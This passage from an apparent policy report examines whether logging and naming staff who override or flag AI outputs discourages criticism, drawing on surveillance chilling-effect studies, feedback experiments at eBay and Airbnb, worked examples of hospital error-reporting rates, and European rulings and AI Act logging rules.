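Penney used that date in an earlier article, *Chilling Effects* (2016). He picked 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords on a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. They included "car bomb" and "jihad", but also "Nigeria" and "pirates". He then counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total.

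His method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The gap between the lines at the event measures the sudden change, and the difference in their slopes shows whether the longer-term trend changed. Comparing average views before and after would be less informative, because views might already have been falling.

Views of the 48 articles dropped by about a third in June 2013. Part of that drop came from the article on Hamas, which got about 72,000 views in an ordinary month but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when there was fighting in Gaza. Without that article, the sudden drop was 24%. The trend also reversed, from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000.

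Penney interprets the reversal as a long-term and possibly permanent effect. He had good reason to leave out the Hamas article, but when it is included, the change in trend is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for a lasting effect is not very secure, since it depends on excluding one article out of 48.

He then narrowed the list to 30 articles that raters considered especially sensitive and compared them with articles that readers should have had little reason to avoid.

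| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Likely to be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | −26% | No |
| 23 articles on domestic security, such as "Coast guard" | −19% | Disputable |
| 34 articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | −2% | Yes |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | No |

Penney subtracts the general fall of 15% and treats the remaining 11 percentage points as consistent with a chilling effect. The remainder would be 24 points if he used the infrastructure articles as the baseline, but only seven if he used the security articles. He calls the fall in the security articles statistically insignificant, although his table shows about a 1 in 100 chance of such a result if nothing had changed. That fall is no longer significant once he corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months, but the fall in the terrorism articles remains significant after the correction,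 at 25%.

A bigger problem is that readership fell almost as much for milder topics as for sensitive ones. Penney asked 415 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to get into trouble if the government found out that they had read about each topic. The average was 1.95, with 2.82 for improvised explosive devices and 1.48 for Nigeria. If people stopped reading out of fear, the articles on explosives should have lost many more readers than the one on Nigeria. But subtracting the results for the 30 sensitive articles from those for the full list without Hamas shows that readership of the other 17, mostly on milder topics such as Iraq, Nigeria and pirates, fell by about 23%.

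Something else may therefore have reduced page views for both groups. Many American students finish school around June, and Penney's model doesn't adjust for seasonal changes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later drop look larger.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, praises Penney's care but points out that he counted only desktop views of the terrorism articles while readers were moving to phones. His figures for the whole of English Wikipedia cover all devices. The move to phones could therefore explain some of the long decline in views of the terrorism articles, but it was too gradual to explain a sudden drop in one month.

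The data also can't show who stopped reading, where they lived or whether they found the same information elsewhere. The sudden drop is real, and surveillance probably contributed to it, but the study is weak evidence of how much it contributed.

### Google searches in 11 countries

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied the same event in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015). They collected weekly figures for 282 search terms throughout 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Some terms came from the Homeland Security list and others from Google's most popular searches of the year. The rest were potentially embarrassing terms, such as "eating disorder", that people at a startup incubator had suggested.

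Nearly 6,000 people each rated one search term on several measures, including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 out of 5 on that measure and "pork" scored 1.16. Marthews and Tucker then tested whether searches for riskier terms fell more after 6 June, allowing for each term's usual popularity, differences between countries and weekly fluctuations.

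This design handles the problem of Nigeria and car bombs better because it uses the full range of ratings. For each extra point on the trouble scale, searches fell by 1.2 points on a Google index that averaged 13, or about 9%. The table shows how this result varied by place and period.

| Period compared | United States | Other ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2013 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Five weeks either side of 6 June 2013 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
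| Same break in June 2012, before the leaks | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The 2012 figures are small enough to be chance, so an ordinary summer dip is unlikely to explain the fall. The ten-week comparison starts in early May, after the Boston bombing, and still shows a fall in the United States. The −0.9 for the other countries would fail the usual test of statistical significance. The American effect is about the same size in the short period as in the whole year, so it didn't fade within a few weeks. The study can't show whether it continued after December.

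Marthews and Tucker's check for the effect of news coverage is much less reassuring. They added the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA to their model, and the results didn't change. But in a given country and week, that number is the same for "pipe bomb" as for "pork", so adding it could hardly have affected the difference between them. The check also doesn't rule out that other news changed people's interest in particular terms.

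The popular searches are also an imperfect comparison group. Google listed them because they were popular in 2013, and several surged late in the year, including "iPhone 5s", "PlayStation 4" and "Nelson Mandela". Those surges would widen the gap between safe and risky terms even if nobody had been frightened. The 2012 test wouldn't detect this, because those products hadn't been launched and Mandela hadn't yet died. But the surges can't fully explain the gap, because searches for the riskier terms also fell, and most of the autumn's news came after the ten-week comparison ended.

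The estimated size of the effect differs between versions of the research. In April 2014, Tucker reported that American searches for government-sensitive terms had fallen by around 5%, in a summary published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). The 2015 paper reports a fall of roughly 10% across all the countries. Google's index adds further uncertainty because it measures relative popularity, not the number of searches. IZA World of Labor, which publishes summaries of economic research, warns that Google doesn't describe its method in enough detail and can't always tell where a search came from.

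In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley accepted that the early draft showed a small but definite change in the United States, but noticed that searches in other privacy-sensitive categories had fallen similarly. He wrote that either something other than fear of the government caused the change, or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. In the 2015 version, searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell abroad but not detectably in the United States.

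Raters thought some of the terms that fell could get them into trouble with an employer. Across all the countries, each extra point on the scale for employer trouble was associated with a fall of 1.4 index points. This would matter for refusal records if people had their employers in mind, but the study can't show that they did, because the terms rated likely to upset an employer were often also rated likely to interest the government.

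Switching to search engines that promised more privacy probably explains little of the fall, since DuckDuckGo, one of the best known, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

Penney's study partly replicates this one on a different website. But he used the same leaks and keywords from the same government, so the two results aren't independent. Both would be wrong if something else had reduced interest in terrorism that summer.

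### Posting an unpopular opinion

An experiment published in 2016 dealt with voicing opinions, which is closer to telling someone they are wrong than reading about car bombs is. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University, showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. She also gave some of them a subtle reminder of government surveillance. She asked participants how willing they would be to express their opinion and whether they thought most people agreed with them.

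She was testing the spiral of silence, the theory that people speak less when they believe they are in the minority. Their silence then makes the majority look even larger, so others in the minority become more reluctant to speak.

The results depended on what participants thought of surveillance. Under surveillance, those who supported it were more willing to speak when they thought the majority agreed with them, and less willing when they thought it didn't. The pattern was weaker among people who merely tolerated surveillance. Fisher (2016) reported in the magazine Reason that people who said they had "nothing to hide" held back the most.

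People who think they have nothing to hide should be the least afraid of punishment, so fear doesn't easily explain why they became quieter in the minority and more talkative in the majority. Penney's idea of conformity fits this pattern better. Similarly, the office staff who most approve of performance monitoring could be the first to stop overriding an AI system that their colleagues like.

But 255 people is a small sample for a finding that combines a reminder, an attitude to surveillance and a belief about the majority. An even split between two conditions and three attitudes would have put about 42 people in each group. Results that appear only in some groups are more likely to be flukes than results that appear across the whole sample, so a larger experiment with the groups fixed in advance would be more convincing.

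Stoycheff also measured what people said they would do, and in practice they may speak up more or less than they predicted. Someone who expects to stay quiet, for example, may post anyway when a friend annoys them. A single questionnaire also doesn't show how long the effect of a reminder lasts. A clerk who is reminded 30 times a day that her name is on the record might become more cautious, or she might stop noticing.

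Surveys that ask people whether they have censored themselves have a similar weakness. The American writers' organisation PEN found in November 2013 that 28% of the members who responded had censored themselves because of the leaks. Writers worried about surveillance were probably more likely to respond, and self-censorship matters more in their profession than in most. The 28% can't be compared with a 10% fall in searches, because a person who avoids one subject counts fully in the survey but barely changes the search figures.

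### From a distant state to a known manager

If refusal records had an effect of the same size, it would be easy to overlook. For example, if clerks challenged 40 of every 100 bad rankings and a new log reduced challenges by 10%, they would challenge 36, and the employer might not notice the drop amid normal monthly variation. These studies don't justify using 10% as a forecast, however, because refusal records differ from government surveillance in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

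*The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) describes a driver who panics at the sight of a police car but pays little attention to mass surveillance. The police car suggests that someone is interested in that driver in particular. NaviHealth's monthly scores also singled out individual case managers, and a supervisor who asks about one person's overrides does so more directly. This suggests that named refusal records in a manager's hands would have a stronger chilling effect than the NSA leaks did.

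The difference between reading and objecting is less clear. Most people who look up dirty bombs don't want anyone to know, so learning that the government might see the search matters a great deal to them. Someone who presses "report a problem" wants the company to read the report and so expects a record of it, but they may not expect their manager to read it or the company to keep the rest of the conversation.

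Objecting may also be part of the job. A nurse who accepts a bad recommendation could harm a patient and be blamed for it, so she has a reason to override it even when she knows others will check. A member of the public loses nothing at work by avoiding an article about terrorism. Stoycheff's participants had no professional duty to object, so their reluctance to post about airstrikes may overstate how readily a professional would keep quiet.

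Workers can also be surer than internet users that they are being monitored. A Google user in 2013 could reasonably think that no one at the NSA would ever look at their searches, while an employee may know that the software logs every override but not what anyone does with the log. Allegheny's hotline staff were in this position when they heard about the monthly meetings. Penney's theory would predict caution in such a case, because people who don't know the rule have to guess what is normal. Publishing the rule might help, but not if it were naviHealth's 1% target.

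Chatbots are a closer comparison than search engines. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025), the computer scientist Koustuv Saha argues that people may stop confiding in chatbots if they believe that companies record and study their conversations. In one of his studies, some people posted less often on social media, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language once they became aware that researchers were monitoring them.

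His argument about chatbots is a prediction based on that and similar research. It is also about how much people reveal about themselves, which is only loosely related to whether they criticise an answer. For example, a user who hides her illness from a chatbot might still press thumbs-down when it gets a date wrong.

### When the notice causes the silence

According to its own slides, the NSA had been collecting data from Microsoft since September 2007 and from Google since January 2009, but the public only found out in June 2013. Marthews and Tucker state explicitly that they measured the effect of this publicity, not of the surveillance itself. Stoycheff's reminder worked similarly, because it changed what participants had in mind without changing who was monitoring them.

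Employers ought to tell employees that their refusals are logged, because employees can't protect themselves from a log they don't know about. But telling them may stop them from objecting. Without the green warning in the Polish software, for example, counsellors might have changed more profiles, but they would have taken a risk without knowing it.

A notice doesn't have to reduce reporting, because its effect depends on what people believed before they read it. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff report 40% of bad outputs if they think their manager can't see their names, and 30% if they think the manager can. If three in ten believe the manager can see their names before any notice, the overall reporting rate is 37%. If everyone believes the notice, a notice that the manager can't see names raises the rate to 40%, and a notice that the manager can see them lowers it to 30%.

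| Notice | Staff who think the manager sees names | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 37% |
| "Your manager can see your name" | 100% | 30% |
| "Your manager cannot see your name" | 0% | 40% |

The second notice lowers the rate by seven points and the third raises it by three. An employer could keep the rate at 37% by saying nothing, but only until someone was disciplined over an override and told the rest of the office. The staff would then learn the information in the second notice, and that their employer had hidden it.

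An employer that wants to be open with staff and still hear their criticism therefore has to change what the manager can see first, and then write the notice. Staff may still not believe the notice, just as a few of the eBay users doubted that the switch would withhold their ID.

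## Experiments on criticism given under one's own name

A promise that managers can't see names helps only if people criticise more freely without their names attached. Experiments on staff appraisals and online marketplaces come closer to testing this than the surveillance studies, in which people avoided reading about topics such as car bombs rather than withholding criticism. Participants in these experiments rate someone who may be able to retaliate, and they tend to be kinder, or to say nothing, when that person will know who rated them. None of the experiments involved AI, so this is evidence from similar settings.

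If a clerk is punished for overriding an AI system, the punishment would come from her manager, not the system. He has more reason to retaliate if he chose the software or promised his own boss that it works. The results are therefore most relevant to workplaces where someone powerful wants the tool to look good, and less relevant to someone using a thumbs-down button at home.

### Rating the boss

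David Antonioni published the best-known experiment on criticism given under one's own name in *Personnel Psychology* in 1994. He had some employees rate their managers anonymously and others under their own names. The named employees gave higher ratings. Managers viewed the process more favorably when they knew who had said what, but employees were more comfortable giving their views anonymously.

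His result doesn't show which ratings were accurate. The named employees may have been flattering their managers, or the anonymous ones may have been unfair to them. Laboratory studies can come closer to settling this because the researchers control the quality of the work being rated. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played supervisors and rated an invented subordinate's clerical work. When the work was poor, students who expected to give the subordinate feedback rated it more leniently than students who didn't.

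The invented subordinate had no power over the students, so they had little to fear from giving a low rating. The prospect of an awkward conversation seems to have been enough to discourage low ratings. If so, some people would stay silent even if retaliation were banned. A clerk might still not want to criticize the repair rankings to the colleague who set them up.

Colleagues who depend on each other have stronger reasons to rate each other kindly. In *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You*, Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied an online retailer where thousands of office staff rate one another every year, and the ratings affect their pay and careers. Employees who rated each other gave higher ratings on average than employees whose ratings went only one way.

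Some of that difference may be due to friendship or familiarity, since staff nominate many of their own raters and tend to pick people similar to themselves. But the difference was larger when the pair could expect to keep rating each other, and when both had strong incentives to cooperate over pay and promotion. Artz and colleagues conclude that strategy explains at least part of the difference under those conditions. The retailer told employees who their raters were but not how each had rated them, so hiding individual ratings wasn't enough to stop people from being generous.

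### What eBay's silent buyers thought

In 2002, a buyer and seller on eBay could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale. Each rating appeared as soon as it was posted, so whoever rated second could see the first rating and return the same one. About 99% of the ratings were positive.

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) tried to infer what people who posted no feedback had thought. Using data from 51,062 rare coin auctions, they estimated how satisfied buyers were and how likely buyers were to post a rating if the seller hadn't yet posted one.

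| How the buyer felt | Estimated share of buyers | Estimated chance of posting a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

These estimates imply that about 10,400 buyers were mildly dissatisfied, but only 163 posted a neutral rating. The figure for very dissatisfied buyers is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 52% to 97%, but they clearly spoke up far more often than mildly dissatisfied buyers.

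Researchers can estimate dissatisfaction from silence if two people can each comment on the same sale. Sellers posted ratings in 77.5% of the auctions and buyers in 67.8%. If they had decided independently whether to post, both would have stayed silent in about 7% of auctions. Both actually stayed silent in 11.8%, so one trader's silence must be linked to the other's.

Both traders may stay silent because a sale was disappointing and neither wants to discuss it. Courtesy may also link their decisions to post, because a rating from one trader prompts a rating from the other. Dellarocas and Wood used the dates of the ratings to separate these two explanations. They assumed that good and bad sales take different lengths of time to settle, and allowed each trader's rating to change the other's chance of posting. They then searched for the mix of satisfaction levels and reporting rates that would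 make the observed ratings, dates and silences most likely.

They also had to assume that traders either rate honestly or say nothing. They proved that their basic model has no unique solution without some restriction of this kind, because different mixes of satisfaction and silence can produce identical ratings. The 20.4% estimate therefore depends on this assumption, and the true figure could be higher if some disappointed buyers posted a positive rating out of politeness.

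The mildly dissatisfied buyers may not have thought leaving a rating was worth the trouble, but retaliation seems to have mattered too. 129 buyers posted a negative rating before the seller had posted anything, and 31 of those sellers (24%) responded with a negative rating. When the buyer posted a positive rating first, fewer than one seller in a thousand responded with a negative one. Some of the 31 may not have been retaliating, since a sale that goes wrong can leave both sides with a fair complaint.

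A seller could rate each sale only once, so a seller who had already posted a positive rating could no longer retaliate against a buyer's negative rating. Very dissatisfied buyers were then about two and a half times as likely to post a negative rating at any given moment, which suggests that fear of retaliation had held some of them back. Mildly dissatisfied buyers, however, became roughly a third as likely to post a neutral rating, apparently to return the favour.

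In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from retaliating against buyers with negative ratings, but buyers still didn't make all their complaints public. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) describes a study of 44 million American transactions from October 2011, in which 0.39% got negative feedback but 1% led to a formal dispute. Some buyers presumably got their money back and saw no need to complain further. Others may have worried about the harassment or lawsuits that Digitopoly mentions.

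### Airbnb hid reviews until both sides had written one

If people withhold criticism because the other side can respond with a negative review, a website can hide each review until both sides have submitted theirs. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, tested changes like this in laboratory markets. They found that changing how feedback reaches traders could make it more accurate and increase both trust and the efficiency of trade.

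*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports an experiment on real guests and hosts at Airbnb, the website for renting homes. Airbnb published the control group's reviews immediately. In the treatment group, it hid each review until both the guest and the host had submitted one, so a guest could no longer read a host's complaint and then write a worse one in return.

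People in the treatment group wrote more reviews, retaliated less and gave lower ratings. The extra reviews came from people who were curious to see what the other side had written, or who wanted their own review to appear.

Airbnb's experiment is stronger evidence than the eBay study because it changed one thing and compared two groups, so nobody had to infer what people who left no review thought. It also separates the effect of retaliation from that of anonymity, because guests and hosts still knew who had reviewed them but could no longer retaliate in their own review of the same stay.

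An employer could copy part of this by keeping override records from managers until they finish the year's appraisals. It would probably work less well than it does for guests and hosts, who rarely meet again, because a manager could still remember a clerk's overrides at the next appraisal.

Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection on Airbnb despite the lower ratings. Adverse selection here means guests booking poor listings because they can't tell them from good ones. More candid reports are of little use if nobody acts on them or if the people reading them already knew enough.

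Similarly, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, built a model of how buyers learn from reviews and fitted it to eBay's records. After 25 transactions, their simulated buyers could identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings were biased. Buyers can still learn from inflated ratings as long as good sellers get better ratings than bad ones.

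### What anonymity costs

The simplest way to protect critics is to leave their names off, but anonymous criticism is easier to ignore. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* examined how managers respond to feedback from their staff. When employees volunteered negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous. Managers responded more to volunteered praise when they didn't know who had given it.

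A likely explanation is that managers look for a motive. An anonymous complaint might come from someone with a grudge, but anonymous praise can't be an attempt to win favour. Negative feedback lost less influence when the organisation required everyone to give feedback, perhaps because managers could no longer assume that only disgruntled people had replied. An employer could apply this to AI by asking every clerk to judge a few of the system's outputs each month, rather than waiting for volunteers.

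Anonymity may also make people careless. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, Mero and Motowidlo (1995) had 247 students watch a videotaped simulation and rate the performance it showed. Those who had to justify their ratings in writing were more accurate. Someone who flags an AI output anonymously can type a reason, but nobody can hold them accountable for it.

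What people think they are accountable for can affect how accurately they rate others. In Doyle's *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, 150 people rated videos of four trainers, either anonymously, accountable for pleasing others, or accountable for accuracy. The group accountable for accuracy was better than the anonymous group at judging how good each trainer was overall compared with the others. This was the only one of four accuracy measures with a clear difference, so the evidence is thin. But it suggests that an employer could get careful reports by having a neutral reviewer see the names and check the reasons, while the manager sees neither.

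The reviewer could also ask the reporter questions, which is impossible when a report is truly anonymous. If a pharmacist flags a dosage recommendation as "wrong for this patient", the developer needs to know whether the software missed an allergy or misread the patient's weight. Without a way to reach the pharmacist, the developer learns little except that something went wrong. Confidential reporting schemes in aviation deal with this by letting an intermediary know who the reporter is.

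People also worry about malicious reports, but we can learn little about them from these experiments, because students have no reason to bear a grudge against a stranger in a video. Malice is probably less of a danger when the target is software, though someone could still file many false reports to get a system removed or to make the colleague who runs it look incompetent. Removing names would make such reports harder to trace, unless each name were replaced with a code.

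### Why falling flags can look like better software

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft 10,000 discharge letters a month, and 5% of the drafts contain an error that matters. Staff flag 10% of the bad drafts. The expected number of flags is:

outputs × share that are bad × reporting rate = 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50

If the hospital starts telling managers who raised each flag and the reporting rate falls to 4%, the log will contain about 20 flags. It would also contain about 20 if the supplier had improved the software so that only 2% of drafts were bad and staff had kept reporting at the earlier rate.

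| | Bad drafts | Reporting rate | Flags | Bad drafts nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| Staff report less | 500 | 4% | 20 | 480 |
| Software improves | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |

A drop from 50 to 20 is too big to be ordinary monthly variation, so the hospital can be confident that something has changed. As with Poland's override rate, it can't tell what changed from the count alone, and collecting the same log for another year won't help. This is a simple version of a problem that Dellarocas and Wood proved exists on eBay. They got around it by using a second trader's view of each sale and an assumption about honesty, but a flag log usually has only one person's view of each output.

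The calculation leaves out mistaken flags. If staff also flag 0.2% of the 9,500 good drafts, that adds 19 flags, for a total of 69. If anonymity doubled the rate of mistaken flags, the total would rise by another 19 even though staff caught no more errors. The hospital therefore has to check whether flags are correct before it treats a rise in them as an improvement.

### When some staff are quieter than others

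Some staff are probably less likely to report errors than others. Agency workers, people on probation and anyone whose visa depends on the job have more to lose by annoying a manager. The flags may therefore not show where errors are most common, although they would if all staff reported at the same rate, as assumed so far.

Say permanent staff handle 8,000 of the hospital's letters during the day, and agency staff handle the other 2,000 at night. The night patients are more complicated, so the software makes more mistakes with them. The agency staff know that the hospital can stop booking them without giving a reason.

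| | Day, permanent staff | Night, agency staff |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that are bad | 4% | 9% |
| Bad drafts | 320 | 180 |
| Reporting rate | 14% | 3% |
| Expected flags | 45 | 5 |
| Flags per 1,000 drafts | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The totals are the same as before, with 500 bad drafts and about 50 flags. The software makes more than twice as many mistakes per draft at night as during the day, but anyone who compared the flags per 1,000 drafts would conclude that it makes half as many. A developer who used the flags to decide what to fix would spend nine tenths of the effort on daytime errors, and night patients would keep getting the worst letters.

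In Hui and colleagues' model, inflated eBay ratings still worked because buyers could tell good sellers from bad ones despite the bias. The hospital's flags ranked day and night in the wrong order, which is much more harmful than a low total.

### Estimating the reporting rate

To find out how much staff are leaving out, the hospital needs to look at drafts that nobody complained about. It could have experienced clinicians check a random 1,000 of the month's 10,000 drafts, whether or not anyone flagged them. The EDPS checklist suggests a 10% sample like this.

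Suppose the clinicians find 50 bad drafts in the sample, or 5%. That implies about 500 bad drafts in the month. If the log has 20 correct flags, the reporting rate is 20 divided by 500, or 4%. If the software had improved so that only 2% of drafts were bad, the clinicians would have found about 20 bad drafts in the sample, and the reporting rate would have been 10%.

Finding 50 bad drafts among 1,000 is compatible with a true share of roughly 3.7% to 6.5%, so the reporting rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 5.5%, which rules out 10%. A sample of 100 would be too small to do so, because the clinicians would expect to find five bad drafts at the estimated reporting rate and two at 10%, and chance could easily explain that difference.

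Planted errors are a more direct test. The hospital could slip 200 drafts with known mistakes into the normal flow and count how many of those drafts staff flag. Eight flags would mean a reporting rate of 4%, and 20 would mean 10%. The hospital already knows which drafts are bad, so nobody has to check a large sample afterwards. But it has to intercept every planted draft that staff approve, before a patient goes home with the wrong dose.

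With 200 planted errors on each shift, the hospital could also expect to see a difference between shifts, with about 28 flags by day and 6 by night. The planted errors would need to be equally hard to spot on both shifts and to resemble the software's real mistakes. If they are more obvious than the real ones, the hospital will overestimate how much its staff report. Staff who learn that tests are under way may also look harder than usual for a few weeks.

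Researchers can also ask the people who stayed silent. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered guests a coupon to review listings that had no reviews. The extra reviews were more negative on average, so the guests who needed a coupon to leave a review seem to have been less happy than those who volunteered.

A low reporting rate could mean that staff were afraid to report the wrong dose or that they never noticed it. The hospital could separate these explanations by showing the same planted drafts to staff who answer anonymously.

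If the hospital recorded which nurse missed which planted error, the record could end up in an appraisal, and staff who expected that would have a reason to flag anything that looked like a test. Counting the results by shift would give the hospital the reporting rates it needs without keeping a score for each nurse.

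## European law: duties to log and limits on using the logs

In December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the food delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated against couriers who went on strike, because its booking system marked them down for missing work regardless of the reason. The ruling is one of several European limits on how companies may use records of refusal. A European Union law will also require organisations to log what some AI systems do, starting in December 2027 at the earliest.

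### How Deliveroo's ranking penalised strikers

Deliveroo's Italian couriers could book work sessions for the following week. Each Monday the calendar opened at 11:00 for the 15% of couriers with the best statistics, at 15:00 for the next 25%, and at 17:00 for everyone else, according to the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021). Each group could take only the sessions that earlier groups had left. Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions, said he could book as many as 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

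A courier's group depended on reliability, which fell when the courier missed a booked session, and participation, which rose when the courier worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. To count as present, couriers had to log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the session's start.

Deliveroo told the court that couriers could cancel until a session started without hurting their statistics, but it warned on its website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower them. Prisco said late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and dropped him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, and Judge Chiara Zompì concluded that a late cancellation could hurt a courier at least through the participation measure.

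If reliability was the share of booked sessions that a courier attended, striking during one of 20 booked sessions would have lowered the courier's score from 100% to 95%. Prisco said the same five-point drop had made him lose most of his hours.

Deliveroo argued that strikers could avoid the penalty by cancelling early, or by logging in and not delivering. Zompì rejected both. Cancelling early would let the company find a replacement, which defeats the purpose of a strike. Logging in meant travelling to the delivery zone, so a striker would have had to turn up for work.

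The company also said that it did not know, and did not want to know, why a courier was absent. Zompì found that ignoring the reasons made the system discriminatory, because it treated a courier who stayed away on a whim the same as one who was on strike, ill or caring for a sick child. A neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whatever the company intended. Deliveroo already corrected the statistics of couriers who had certain accidents or couldn't log in because the system had crashed, so it could have made other exceptions.

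Zompì ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000, publish the ruling on its website and in its platform's FAQ, and pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. She couldn't order Deliveroo to stop using the system because it had already done so on 2 November 2020.

Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that whenever her union proposed a strike, couriers replied that they would lose future work as well as a day's pay. This is second-hand evidence from one side of a lawsuit, but it describes a chilling effect with a known penalty, whereas staff in Allegheny County were guessing what the monthly meetings meant. The couriers' situation is only similar to AI refusals, because they were refusing to work, not rejecting an AI system's output.

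*Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), a law journal article, calls the ruling probably the first in Europe on algorithmic discrimination. But the ruling would help few of the people in this report's other cases, because discrimination law covers grounds such as union activity, disability and religion, not a professional opinion that the software is wrong. A hospital that marked doctors down for overrides without asking their reasons would repeat Deliveroo's mistake, but the doctors would usually have to challenge it under a different law.

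### Declined orders at Foodinho

Few laws protect refusals as directly as an Italian one that, since 2019, has banned platforms from excluding self-employed couriers, or giving them less work, because they declined a job. Declining a delivery more closely resembles refusing an AI output when an algorithm chose the courier.

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, assigned orders with an algorithm called Jarvis and used a separate "excellence score" to decide who could book shifts first. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €2.6 million and told it to check that its algorithms did not discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021).

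Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* gives the weights in the score: 35% for work in busy hours, 35% for "platform productivity", 15% for customers' ratings, 10% for orders delivered, and 5% for ratings from restaurants and other partners. A courier who declined orders would presumably deliver fewer, and so could lose points even if the software never counted refusals.

The Garante returned to Foodinho in 2024. Garante Privacy (2024) records the company's assurances that it never deactivates an account because a courier declines work, that reassigning an order does not affect the first courier's score or chance of further orders, and that it never removes couriers from a booked slot for refusing. These are the company's statements, not findings by the authority. To test them, an investigator would need to compare the scores and later bookings of couriers who declined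 many orders with those of similar couriers who declined few.

The 2024 decision did find that Foodinho had not given couriers a way to request human intervention or contest automated decisions, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024). Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* reports that the 2021 decision had already found a breach of Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which guarantees those rights. The 2024 fine was €5 million. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) adds that the company had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings and follow Italian rules on monitoring workers remotely.

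### What the AI Act requires in a log

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems count as high-risk because of what they do, such as evaluating staff or assessing credit. Others are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes, and events that help the provider and deployer monitor the system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The article doesn't mention overrides, but repeated overrides often indicate a fault, so a provider whose software has an override button would be wise to log its use. The software can't record an override made outside it, such as when a doctor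 ignores the screen and writes a different dose on paper.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, decide not to use it, or stop it. They don't have to justify an override, whereas Polish job centre counsellors did. But the article doesn't protect them from an employer who punishes them for overriding the system.

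Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change it.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that they will be "subject to" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This duty clearly covers a nurse whose shifts or appraisals depend on an AI system, but it may not cover a nurse who uses one to treat patients. Even if it does, the notice doesn't have to mention that the system logs her overrides.

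The Act requires names in the log only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. An officer who rejects a match therefore leaves a record of the refusal under her own name. The rule has a strong reason behind it, since a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

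EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Article 12 requires logs to name the people who carry out the check "as referred to in Article 14(5)", so it is unclear whether the logs must name an officer who checks a match alone under this exception.

| Information | Must the log contain it? |
|---|---|
| Events that help to reveal risks or monitor the system | Yes |
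| An override | Not mentioned, but often relevant to monitoring |
| The reason for an override | No |
| The name of the person who overrode the output | No, except when verifying remote biometric matches |
| The database searched and the input that produced a match | Only for remote biometric identification |

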